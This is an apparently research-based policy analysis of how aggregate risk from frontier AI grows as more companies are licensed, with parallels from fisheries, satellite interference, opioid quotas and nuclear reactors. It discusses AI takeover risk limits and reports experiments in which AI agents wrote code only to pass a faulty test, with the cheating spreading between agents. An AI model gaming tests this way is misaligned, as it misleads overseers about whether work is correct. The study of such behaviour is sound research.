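If the average risk from a model above 10²⁶ operations stayed the same, the total risk from such models would more than triple in the two years after 2026. The risk per model would have to fall by 70% in that time to keep the total constant.

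Epoch AI, the research group whose database Kumar and Manning used, gives similar numbers in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 if investment turns out much lower or higher than expected) and more than 200 by 2030.

The forecasts fit the counts so far. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models, plus 22 that the group could not rule out. Kumar and Manning expected the number to rise from 23 to 45 during 2025. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ operations, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

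The evidence for 2026 is less precise. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the coming months. This is compatible with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 new ones for the whole year. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so any count is partly an estimate. The true number may also be higher than the forecasts, because the database behind them leaves out many less prominent models and Epoch AI counts a model and its later refinements as one.

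Whether exposure is growing this fast depends on which models are dangerous. Kumar and Manning also forecast that the number of new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one would stay at about 15 a year until 2028. This supports Belfield's expectation that regulators would face at most about 20 frontier runs a year. The number of new dangerous models would hardly grow if only frontier models were dangerous, but it would rise every year if all models above a fixed level of ability were.

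Neither forecast includes how many copies of each model are running. If exposure is better measured by how much work models do, and that work grows as fast as total AI computing, the risk per unit of work would have to fall by about three quarters every year to keep total risk from rising.

### The chance of at least one disaster

Adding up expected harm makes sense for fraud, which happens all the time and in varying amounts. For a disaster people might not recover from, the chance that it happens at all is more useful to know.

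Suppose each company has a chance *p* of causing the disaster in any month, and that these chances are independent. The chance of getting through one company's month safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* such months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The AI Futures Project gave a numerical example in its August proposal to limit the risk from each company. It supposed that AI would take a year and a half, at full speed, to go from automating all coding to beating the best human experts at almost every mental task. It put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75%. Regulation might reduce this to about 40% without letting China take the lead. The group calculated that three frontier companies could then each be allowed a risk of roughly 1% a month.

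Three companies operating for 17 months make 51 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% chance of a takeover, the total chance is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. Under entry licensing, more companies could qualify. Six companies would make 102 company-months and raise the chance to about 64%, and each company would have to halve its monthly risk to bring the total back to 40%.

| Companies | Chance of a takeover in 17 months at 1% a month each | Monthly limit per company that keeps the chance at 40% |
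| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 3% |
| 3 | 40% | 1% |
| 6 | 64% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 75% | 0.38% |
| 12 | 87% | 0.25% |

With eight companies, the chance of a takeover is 75%, the same as the group's estimate for three companies with no limit. All eight would be complying with a rule that made each of them much safer than an unregulated company.

A monthly limit also doesn't restrict how many months the risk continues. The proposal is meant to slow AI development, so the dangerous period would probably last longer. If it lasted three years, three companies that each ran a 1% risk per month would create a combined risk of 66%. Slowing down would still be worthwhile if companies used the time to reduce their monthly risk to well below 1%, but the limit would not require them to.

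These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The AI Futures Project is very unsure about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. Its 1% is an average over a period that it expects to become more dangerous in the later months. It also admits that a 1% chance of such a disaster is "enormously high" by the standards of other industries.

### Dividing a limit among companies

A regulator could instead choose an acceptable total risk and divide it among the companies. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how other industries set risk thresholds, meaning limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold that covers a smaller part of the overall risk has to be stricter.

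US rules for rocket launches used to limit each hazard separately, allowing a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with the current single limit of 100 in a million for all the hazards together, which is roughly the sum of the old limits.

The same reasoning could apply to companies, but the launch rule does not apply it to them. The rule adds up the hazards from one launch but not the risk from all launches, so ten times as many launches can mean ten times as many expected casualties without anyone breaking the rule.

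Many regulators also have a "societal risk threshold", which usually limits the chance that a single event kills a group of people, not the total risk to society. The Dutch nuclear industry's threshold is a chance of one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and a hundred times lower for one that kills 100. The threshold is stricter for worse accidents, but it does not depend on how many plants there are.

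Suppose a government wanted to keep the chance of an AI takeover from three companies' systems below 1% over 17 months, instead of 40%. Each company's risk could then be at most about one in 5,000 a month. If a fourth company joined, the limit for each would have to fall to about one in 6,800.

Koessler and colleagues think current risk estimates are too unreliable to settle decisions about frontier models, but can inform them. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and use risk estimates to help set them. These thresholds again limit each model separately.

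### If every company has the same flaw

The calculations above assume that one company's failure is unrelated to another's, which is probably not quite true. Frontier companies use similar training methods and buy similar chips, and some train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Licensing may make their failures more closely related, because every company has to pass the same tests, and a danger that the tests miss could be present in every licensed model.

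In the extreme case, all the risk comes from a single shared flaw. Three companies then share one 1% chance of disaster each month instead of each having its own. The chance of a disaster over 17 months is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%, and it stays at 16% with six or twelve companies. But if the disaster happens, every company's systems fail together.

A shared flaw could be more or less dangerous than separate flaws, depending on whether people could cope with one failure. If a single AI system that escaped control could take over permanently, a shared flaw would be less dangerous, because there would be fewer chances for something to go wrong.

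A shared flaw would be far worse for other harms. Suppose hospitals and power companies could switch to another supplier if one company's models stopped working properly, so disaster would happen only if all three suppliers failed in the same month. The chance of that over 17 months would be about one in 59,000 if the suppliers failed independently, but 16% if they all failed together because of one shared flaw. Banks can fail together in a similar way when many hold the same kind of bad loan.

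The expected number of company failures over 17 months is about 0.5 in both cases, so a regulator who only added up expected harm would miss this difference and treat the two cases as equally dangerous.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two extremes. If half of each company's 1% came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one failure over 17 months would be 29% with three companies and 45% with six. New companies would still add to the risk, though by less than if their failures were independent. No one has a good estimate of how much of the risk from frontier AI is shared, and a regulator could not find out by examining one company at a time.

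### Judging each new model against the last

Many discussions of AI safety focus on marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Measuring marginal risk makes sense for dangers that existed before AI. Criminals already attack computer systems, so a regulator deciding whether to approve a model should ask how much worse it would make those attacks. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer thresholds for such dangers to be based on the increase in risk.

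Each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 5%. The second model can then add 5% to a risk that already includes the first, and so on. Twenty approvals at that limit would multiply the original risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. At the rate of 15 models a year that Kumar and Manning forecast near the frontier, this would take 16 months.

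Koessler and colleagues warn against measuring increases in risk as percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each model could add only a fixed amount, equal to 5% of the original risk, twenty approvals would double the risk. The total would grow more slowly than if the increases compounded, but it would still have no limit.

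This calculation assumes that every model uses its full allowance and that nothing reduces the risk in the meantime. Better defences would lower the baseline, and some models might help to build them. Even so, the rule would not guarantee that the risk fell.

The problem can be worse when models are very similar. If ten companies have equally dangerous models ready, each can truthfully argue that its release would add almost no risk once the others are out. Koessler and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models, its competitors' current models, or those that competitors are expected to release soon. If it includes expected models, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

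A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a certain date and refusing any model that would raise total risk more than 5% above it. That would be an aggregate cap on risk, and the first few models might use up the whole allowance.

### What companies promise to do if a rival is careless

Leading companies' safety rules take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has a section on marginal risk. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

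OpenAI set four conditions for this. It would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective.

The condition about overall risk comes closest to a limit on the total. But OpenAI itself would judge each adjustment separately, and several increases that were each too small to be "meaningful" could add up, as with the 5% rule.

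Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The company's earlier policies also allowed exceptions. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic about an earlier version of the policy, the company could always drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

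*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and her co-authors worked, credits Anthropic with being honest about this and argues that an honest policy is better than promises a company will not keep. But it warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Each company's safeguards would then depend partly on the least careful company in the field.

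The same policy could also help to measure the total, because Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports should describe a model's absolute risk even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If every developer published such reports in a comparable form, a regulator could try to add them up. None of these rules currently gives anyone that job.

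Even without a cap, licensing could impose the same safeguards on every company, so that none could use a careless competitor as an excuse for weak safeguards. Companies outside the regulator's reach might still set a bad example.

### More competitors can make each one less careful

The calculations so far treat each company's risk as fixed, but a company may take more risks when it has more competitors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

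In their model, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a level of care, *s*, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by another team at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks another team's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

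When each team knows its own skill but not the others', the best choice for a team, given that the others are making their best choices too, is

*s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With full enmity this becomes *c*/*n*, so a team of given skill takes half as much care if the number of teams doubles.

Suppose the teams' skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With full enmity, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. With no enmity, the chance falls from 33% with two teams to 17% with five. The best of five teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can be more careful and still win. Additional teams therefore reduce the risk if the teams hardly mind losing, but in this example five teams are more dangerous than two once enmity, *e*, is above about 0.09.

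Entry licensing can therefore reduce total risk in a way that the simple sum leaves out. If the cost of getting a licence keeps some companies out, the remaining ones may feel less pressure to cut corners. A compulsory standard would also set a minimum for *s*, so no team could win by taking less care than that. Licensing may reduce competition by protecting the leading companies, as its critics worry, but in this model less competition is usually safer.

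But this effect is only a by-product of entry licensing, which does not set *n*. If the industry is very profitable, many companies may decide the licence is worth the cost.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams could be more dangerous when they knew more about each other. If skills range from 0 to 4 and there are two teams with full enmity, the chance of disaster is 8% when each knows only its own skill, but 23% when each knows both. A team that can see a close competitor behind it knows that being careful could lose it the race. Licensing rules that make companies publish details of their models' abilities might have this effect. The rules might also let outsiders spot dangers, which isn't part of the paper's model.

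Unlike the competitors in the model, real AI companies compete for years over many products, and some of their safety work makes a product better instead of slowing it down. The model also has no regulator. It gives good reason to expect that the number of competitors affects how careful they are, but its percentages are not estimates of the danger from AI.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

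AI systems can also affect one another directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, reported 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents running on six frontier models. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass the test.

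When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it. Agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and passed the tests cheated 94% of the time, while those that could see only honest work cheated 4% of the time.

A regulator who had tested one agent at a time would have seen only the 7%. In the formula for total harm, *r* was about 13 times as high in a team where one agent had cheated successfully as for an agent working alone, even though the model and its instructions were the same.

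In one experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a rejected cheat still copied it. The record may have shown agents how to cheat, as well as making cheating seem permitted, since a teammate's cheat was the only working example of how to pass the faulty test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated.

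The results varied widely between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

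The differences between models are encouraging for licensing. If some models resist bad examples, a regulator could require every model to do so and test each one in a group before approval. This standard would still apply to each model separately, but the tests would better reflect how models behave in use.

The experiments are less informative about harm between companies. All the agents in the networks ran on the same model, so Vaid did not test whether cheating would spread from one company's agents to another's. The tasks were also programming exercises in which cheating hurt nobody. An agent that copies a trick for passing a test might not copy something more obviously harmful.

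A limit on the number of agents would have made little difference here. Agents rarely cheated in large teams when the shared record was empty. None of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. Once the others could see an accepted cheat, it could spread in a team of four. Warnings worked better than smaller teams would have. In one experiment with a single cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after a second.

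## Fisheries, satellites and opioids: licences joined to a total limit

Officials in other fields have dealt with totals that kept growing while licensees obeyed the rules. Canada first limited the number of salmon boats in British Columbia, and later limited how much of several other species its fleets could catch. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, limits the interference from each low-orbit satellite system and from all of them combined. The United States sets a yearly maximum for how much of each opioid its manufacturers may produce in total. These limits ran into different difficulties that anyone designing a cap for AI would probably face too.

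### Why a fixed number of boats did not limit fishing

From 1969, Canada's federal government restricted the number of boats that could fish commercially for salmon in British Columbia, a policy called limited entry. Limited entry is stricter than most proposals for licensing AI. The equivalent would be a rule that allowed only, say, five frontier developers.

Canada had tried something similar in 1889, when the government allowed only 500 boats to fish the Fraser River with gillnets. In *Turning Points in the Development of the British Columbia Salmon Fishery*, Millerd (2000) writes that political pressure usually led governments to abandon efficient arrangements and open the fishery to everyone, after which they needed detailed regulations and enforcement.

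The amount of fishing depends on the number of boats, how many days they fish and how much each can catch in a day. Limited entry fixes only the number of boats. Suppose 100 licensed boats each become 3% better at catching fish every year, through bigger engines, better sonar and larger nets. The fleet's fishing power would double in less than 24 years without any new boats. Every owner has a reason to keep investing, because other boats can catch whatever fish theirs leaves in the water.

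Canadian officials also tried to control boat size. At first an owner could replace a small licensed boat with a bigger one. When officials required the new boat to have no more tonnage than the old, owners bought several small boats, retired them and put the combined tonnage into one large seiner, a boat that surrounds whole schools of fish with a net. A seiner could catch far more than small boats of the same total tonnage. Boyce (2004), an economist, reports considerable evidence from fisheries that people limited in one input use more of another. He adds that rules shortening the season have led to fishing during storms and to less seaworthy boats.

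After more than twenty years of limited entry, British Columbia's salmon fishery was in crisis. Licensing was not the only cause, since a study by the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, the state agency that issues Alaska's fishing permits, describes a shortage of fish and a weak market in the early 1990s. In 1996 the Canadian government responded with the Mifflin Plan, which aimed to shrink the fleet. Limited entry does seem to have stabilised the amount of fishing in some other places, but it does so only if owners cannot easily make up for having fewer boats.

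### Limiting the catch, and deciding who gets it

A more direct method is to limit the catch itself. Scientists estimate how many fish the fleet can catch without depleting the stock, officials set a total allowable catch for the year, and the season closes when the fleet reaches it. This aggregate cap stays the same even if boats get better engines.

But a cap of this kind creates a race. If 100 boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes and nobody has a right to a particular share, a captain who waits for calm weather or a better price may find the others have already caught everything. Owners therefore keep buying faster boats to win a bigger part of the same total. They also have a reason to lobby for a higher limit, since an owner who accepts a lower one this year has no guarantee of catching any of the extra fish it leaves for later.

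British Columbia's fishery for geoducks, a large clam, went through these stages in little more than a decade. It opened in 1976, and for the first three years it was open to anyone and had no catch limit. The government then introduced limited entry and a total allowable catch. According to the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, there was still too much fishing effort, and in 1989 the industry asked for a quota for each vessel. The province's halibut, sablefish and groundfish trawl fisheries made a similar change. *Impacts of harvesting rights in Canadian Pacific fisheries* (Munro, Turris and colleagues, 2009) describes their earlier system as limited entry combined with "Olympic style" competition for the total catch.

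Under individual quotas, each boat or company receives a fixed percentage of the total catch limit. The owner of a boat with 1% of a 1,000-tonne limit may catch 10 tonnes at any time. If the stock recovers and officials raise the limit to 2,000 tonnes, the owner may catch 20. Owners therefore have less reason to race for fish and more reason to accept a low limit while the stock recovers. In many places they can also sell or lease their quotas, which economists then call individual transferable quotas.

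Costello et al. (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested whether transferable quotas protect fish. They collected catch records for 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003 and found that 121, about 1%, had adopted transferable quotas or something close to them by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to that point. About 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the rate among fisheries with these quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

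That comparison could be misleading if governments had introduced quotas mainly where fish were already doing well. The researchers therefore limited the comparison to ecosystems or kinds of fish that had at least one quota fishery, matched quota fisheries with similar ones elsewhere, and looked at how individual fisheries changed after adopting quotas. In the matched comparison, quota fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed, and each extra year under quotas reduced the chance by a further 0.4 to 0.5 points. The yearly effect is more convincing evidence, because choosing healthy fisheries for quotas would more easily explain a constant gap than a growing one. Collapse was becoming more common in other fisheries worldwide by about half a point a year, so the yearly effect was about large enough to cancel that trend. In a simulation in which every fishery had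 switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% had collapsed by 2003.

The study is stronger evidence for individual quotas than for total catch limits. Some fisheries in the comparison group had a total limit but no individual shares, and others had no limit at all, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from the limit, from dividing it into shares, or from the closer monitoring that individual quotas require. Quotas were also concentrated in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, and matching fisheries by ecosystem or species does not remove every difference in how well governments manage them.

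Catch size is also a rough guide to the number of fish left. A strict limit that allows a stock to recover can make the fishery look collapsed because catches fall. Costello et al. used catches because nobody had a worldwide database of fish stocks, and they think their definition makes the test harder for quotas to pass. Later studies have supported some of their findings and challenged others. Costello et al. also warned against treating their results as a blanket endorsement of quotas.

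These systems also face a social objection. NiCHE's *Troubling the License* (2020), an essay on British Columbia from a Canadian network of environmental historians, explains that the systems' designers generally expect the most efficient fishers to accumulate quotas while others leave the industry. It adds that some communities have managed their own fishing grounds effectively by other means.

The experience of fisheries suggests that a government capping AI research compute should divide the total among companies when it sets the cap. If the law set only a yearly total of chip-hours, companies would have a reason to start their largest training runs in January, before their rivals used up the allowance. Fixed shares would remove that reason, though if companies could sell their shares, the richest few might end up with them. A government could divide chip-hours as it divides a catch, but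 models would be harder to divide because any number of people can use the same one.

### Satellites: a limit for each system and a limit for all

Companies such as SpaceX provide internet access from thousands of satellites in low orbits, which move quickly across the sky. Older operators mostly use geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, so a dish on the ground can stay fixed in one direction. The two groups share some frequencies. If a low-orbit satellite passes close to the line between a dish and its geostationary satellite, it can interfere with the signal.

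In 2000 an ITU conference adopted limits on this interference. Engineers measure it as "equivalent power flux-density" (EPFD), which is roughly the power a dish receives from all the satellites in a system, given where the dish points. The limit applies to a whole system, so SpaceX does not get a larger allowance by adding satellites to its Starlink network, which passed 10,000 this year. The conference also adopted a separate limit on the combined interference from all low-orbit systems, which caps the harm itself, whereas Singapore caps the number of cars.

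ITU's *Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023) explains that engineers derived the limit for each system from the total interference that geostationary networks could tolerate, assuming there would effectively be no more than 3.5 systems. In the simplest version of this calculation, each system may cause 1/3.5, or about 29%, of the permitted total, though the real limits vary with the size of the dish and the percentage of time. Three systems at their individual limits would cause 86% of the permitted total. Seven would cause twice the permitted total, even though each complied with its own limit.

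The figure includes a half because it is an "effective" number of systems, which can differ from the actual number. Low-orbit systems have different designs and do not all interfere in the same place at the same time. They also have to avoid interfering with one another, and the precautions they take reduce interference to everyone else. For these reasons the ITU expected the number of systems sharing a frequency to remain small and the combined interference to stay low, but it acknowledged that the total might sometimes exceed the limit.

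If that happens, the governments responsible for the low-orbit systems must quickly reduce the interference, unless the government responsible for the affected geostationary network accepts a higher level. They are also meant to meet regularly, perhaps once a year, to calculate the total and decide how to share the allowance "fairly". The resolution leaves them to work out what is fair, and it has no formula that shrinks each operator's share when a new one arrives.

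Governments cannot yet use those meetings for their main purpose. Under the 2023 version of the resolution, they may hold only organisational meetings until the ITU adopts a suitable method for calculating the total. The ITU wants one by 30 July 2027 if possible, about 27 years after it adopted the limit. In April 2026 the Luxembourg satellite company SES was still submitting ideas for the method, in *Proposals on aggregate epfd methodologies as required under Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2026).

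Counting satellite systems is also difficult, because some operators have registered one system through several filings, sometimes in different countries. If officials treated each filing as a separate system, the operator could claim several allowances. An AI company might do the same by setting up subsidiaries, each with its own licence and risk limit.

The United States has now abandoned both limits within its own territory. In *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), adopted on 30 April, the FCC replaced them with rules about the effect on geostationary customers. A low-orbit system may reduce the average data rate of a modern geostationary link by up to 3% and make the link unavailable for an extra 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. The FCC acted because companies had convinced it that the old limits were much stricter than necessary. SpaceX and Amazon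 told it that relaxing them could increase capacity by 100% to 700% with the same number of satellites.

The new American rules apply to each system separately. If five systems each used the full 0.1%, and their interference never overlapped, a geostationary customer could lose service for almost 44 extra hours a year. The FCC expects the real effect to be smaller because the systems will also avoid each other. It refused to set a limit on the total because none of the companies asking for one had submitted a study of combined interference or proposed a figure, and because governments had still not settled how to apply the ITU's version. It also argued that holding back new companies because of interference that might never occur would reduce competition. The FCC said it could reconsider if somebody demonstrated a need.

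While regulators wait, the first companies may use up the available room. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Still at Odds on Sharing Rules with SES, Viasat* (2026) quotes Armand Musey, the founder of the consultancy Summit Ridge Group. He thought regulators could probably raise power levels safely, but that doing so might make it difficult to add more low-orbit networks later. By the time anyone proved that the total was too high, millions of the existing operators' customers would depend on the extra capacity.

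The ITU limits still apply internationally. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, Kane and Scherer (2026) call for the ITU to relax them at its next conference, in Shanghai in October and November 2027. They argue that rules should allow some interference when the extra service is worth more than the harm from that interference. But Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Prioritize Satellite Spectrum Sharing at WRC, Groups Say* (2026) reported in July that the change was not on the agenda, which would make it hard to achieve.

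The ITU set each system's limit by guessing how many systems there would be, and put off deciding what to do if the guess was wrong. The AI Futures Project's 1% monthly limit, calculated for three companies, has the same weakness. A law could avoid it by stating the total limit and automatically reducing every company's share whenever another company got a licence. Regulators would also need to agree on a way to estimate the combined risk before issuing the first licences, because companies that already hold licences have little reason to help develop a calculation that could force them to cut back.

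### Opioids: a total that followed demand

The American system for opioids has the parts that the salmon and satellite rules lacked. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors who handle these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can refuse, suspend or revoke a registration. Every year the DEA also limits how much of each of the most tightly controlled drugs all manufacturers together may make, and divides this aggregate production quota among them.

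The Justice Department's internal watchdog examined how this had worked. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) gives the quotas for oxycodone, the opioid in the painkiller OxyContin:

| Year | National production quota for oxycodone |
| --- | --- |
| 2002 | 34,482 kg |
| 2013 | 153,750 kg |
| 2014 | 149,375 kg |
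| 2015 | 141,375 kg |
| 2016 | 139,150 kg |
| 2017 | 101,500 kg |
| 2018 | 95,692 kg |

The quota rose by 346% between 2002 and 2013. Some press coverage, including WTTW's *Watchdog Finds DEA was ‘Slow to Respond’ to Opioid Epidemic* (2019), put the increase at nearly 400%, and the inspector general later revised the report to clarify the figure. Measuring from 2002 may slightly exaggerate the rise, because the DEA had deliberately held the quota down that year.

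Meanwhile, deaths from opioid overdoses rose from nearly 3 per 100,000 Americans in 2000 to 15 per 100,000 in 2017, when 47,600 people died. The inspector general also wrote that the death rate grew by 8% a year from 1999 to 2013 and by 71% a year from 2013 to 2017. Those growth rates cannot describe all opioid deaths, because four years of 71% growth ending at 15 per 100,000 would put the 2013 rate below 2, lower than in 2000. They probably describe deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, which were rare at first.

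The quota rose with consumption because the DEA set it to meet the country's need for medicine, research, industry and export, after receiving an estimate from the FDA. During the early years of the epidemic, doctors were prescribing far more opioids. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002. Some of those patients needed the drug, but others had visited several doctors until one agreed to prescribe it, or had gone to "pill mills", clinics that handed out large amounts of painkillers without a proper medical reason. An estimate of medical need that relies on prescriptions counts all of these patients.

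The DEA knew about this problem. When sales of OxyContin soared after its 1996 launch, the agency asked the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, to justify its quota requests and gave it less than it wanted. But the DEA told congressional auditors that it had trouble finding a level that would supply patients properly while limiting abuse. A quota that was too low could leave people in severe pain untreated, and that harm would be easy to trace to the agency. In the following years the DEA raised the quota again.

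WTTW reports that manufacturers used the quota to defend themselves, saying in court filings that they had kept increasing production because the DEA said they should. Companies facing lawsuits had an obvious motive to say so, but they could make this argument only because the government had approved the total.

The DEA also did little to screen the people it registered. It had 1.7 million registrants and mostly trusted applicants to disclose past misconduct. Someone whose registration it had revoked could apply again the next day. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious orders, but the DEA's database contained reports from only eight. Tighter screening might have stopped some pill mills regardless of the quota.

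In 2017 the DEA cut the quotas for most of these drugs, including oxycodone, by about a quarter. It made a smaller cut the next year, which left the oxycodone quota at 2.8 times its 2002 level. By then illegally made fentanyl was the main cause of overdose deaths, and production quotas did not apply to its makers. Nearly 80% of those who began using illegal opioids in the 2000s had first misused prescription ones, so a lower quota ten years earlier might have kept some of them from becoming addicted. The 2017 cut came too late to do that. A presidential commission mentioned the possibility that scarcer and more expensive prescription drugs had contributed to the rise in heroin and illegal synthetic opioids.

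Officials set a fishing limit by estimating how many fish the stock can lose. The DEA set its limit by estimating how much of each opioid people would legitimately use, so the limit rose along with use. A cap on AI compute could rise in the same way if officials renewed it each year based on companies' forecasts. Most of the planned uses would be good, and the people who lost them would complain at once, whereas nobody would notice a disaster that a lower cap had prevented. To hold down risk, a law would have to base the cap on evidence about danger and specify in advance which findings would force officials to lower it.

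In 2018 the DEA changed its rules to list the diversion of drugs to illegal users among the factors its administrator can consider when setting quotas. The administrator could already consider "any relevant factor", and had used that power to make the 2017 cuts. The new rule made the reasons for a cut more explicit, but still did not require a cut when deaths rose.

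## Reactors, airliners, laboratories and banks: licences without a total limit

Salmon boats, satellite companies and opioid makers all faced a limit on some total, even if it worked badly. Most licensed industries face none. American regulators approve each nuclear reactor, airliner design, bank and laboratory that keeps the most dangerous germs, but they don't limit the number of any of these. Air travel grew enormously while deaths fell. The record in the other three fields is much less reassuring.

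### Reactors: a safety benchmark times the world fleet

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) promised to state openly how safe a reactor ought to be. This led to its *Policy Statement on Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (1983). In June 1990 the commissioners approved a target for preventing accidents, which was that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should be no more than one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

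This benchmark is looser than a licence condition. According to NRC (1997), a staff paper, the commission meant it for judging regulations in general, for example to screen proposed safety improvements to existing plants, and not for decisions about a particular plant. The NRC's expert advisers wanted to make it a fundamental goal. NRC (2000), which covers the commissioners' votes on the idea, records the counter-argument that the agency's mission was to protect the public and the environment, and that the safety of the reactor itself was the owner's responsibility. The commission turned the advisers down, according to a transcript of their later discussion.

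The benchmark also doesn't depend on how many reactors there are. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, reports 415 in operation worldwide. If each had exactly a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage every year, the world could expect a core-damage accident about every 24 years. World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* uses a wider definition and lists 438 operable reactors, with 80 more under construction. If all 518 were running at the same risk, the world could expect one about every 19 years.

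The ages of operating reactors in *Age Distribution*, a table from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, add up to about 13,500 reactor-years. Including closed reactors brings the world's total to roughly 20,000. At the benchmark rate, we would expect two core-damage accidents in that time. Commercial power stations have had three famous ones, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so these accidents destroyed or badly damaged five cores. Counting the few early reactors that melted some of their fuel would raise the number.

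If accidents struck at random at the benchmark rate, the chance of three or more by now would be about one in three, and the chance of five or more about one in 20. The record therefore fits the benchmark fairly well if Fukushima counts as one accident (three in total), and rather badly if it counts as three (five in total). The benchmark applies to each reactor, which favours counting the three that failed at Fukushima separately, although they were one disaster in the sense that a single tsunami knocked out the power that cooled them all.

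Researchers disagree about what rate of severe reactor accidents to expect. In 2012 a group at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany divided 14,500 reactor-years by four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, and got one severe accident per 3,625 reactor-years. It left out Three Mile Island, which released little radiation. The group rounded the rate to one per 5,000 and concluded that the world could expect a severe accident every 10 to 20 years. Japanese utilities instead list the ways equipment could fail, estimate how likely each one is and combine the results, which gives a core-damage rate between one in 100,000 and one in a million per reactor-year.

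| Source of the rate | Chance per reactor-year | Expected interval with 415 reactors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World record, counting five damaged cores | 1 in 4,000 | 10 years |
| Max Planck group, severe accidents only | 1 in 5,000 | 12 years |
| World record, counting three accidents | 1 in 6,700 | 16 years |
| NRC benchmark | 1 in 10,000 | 24 years |
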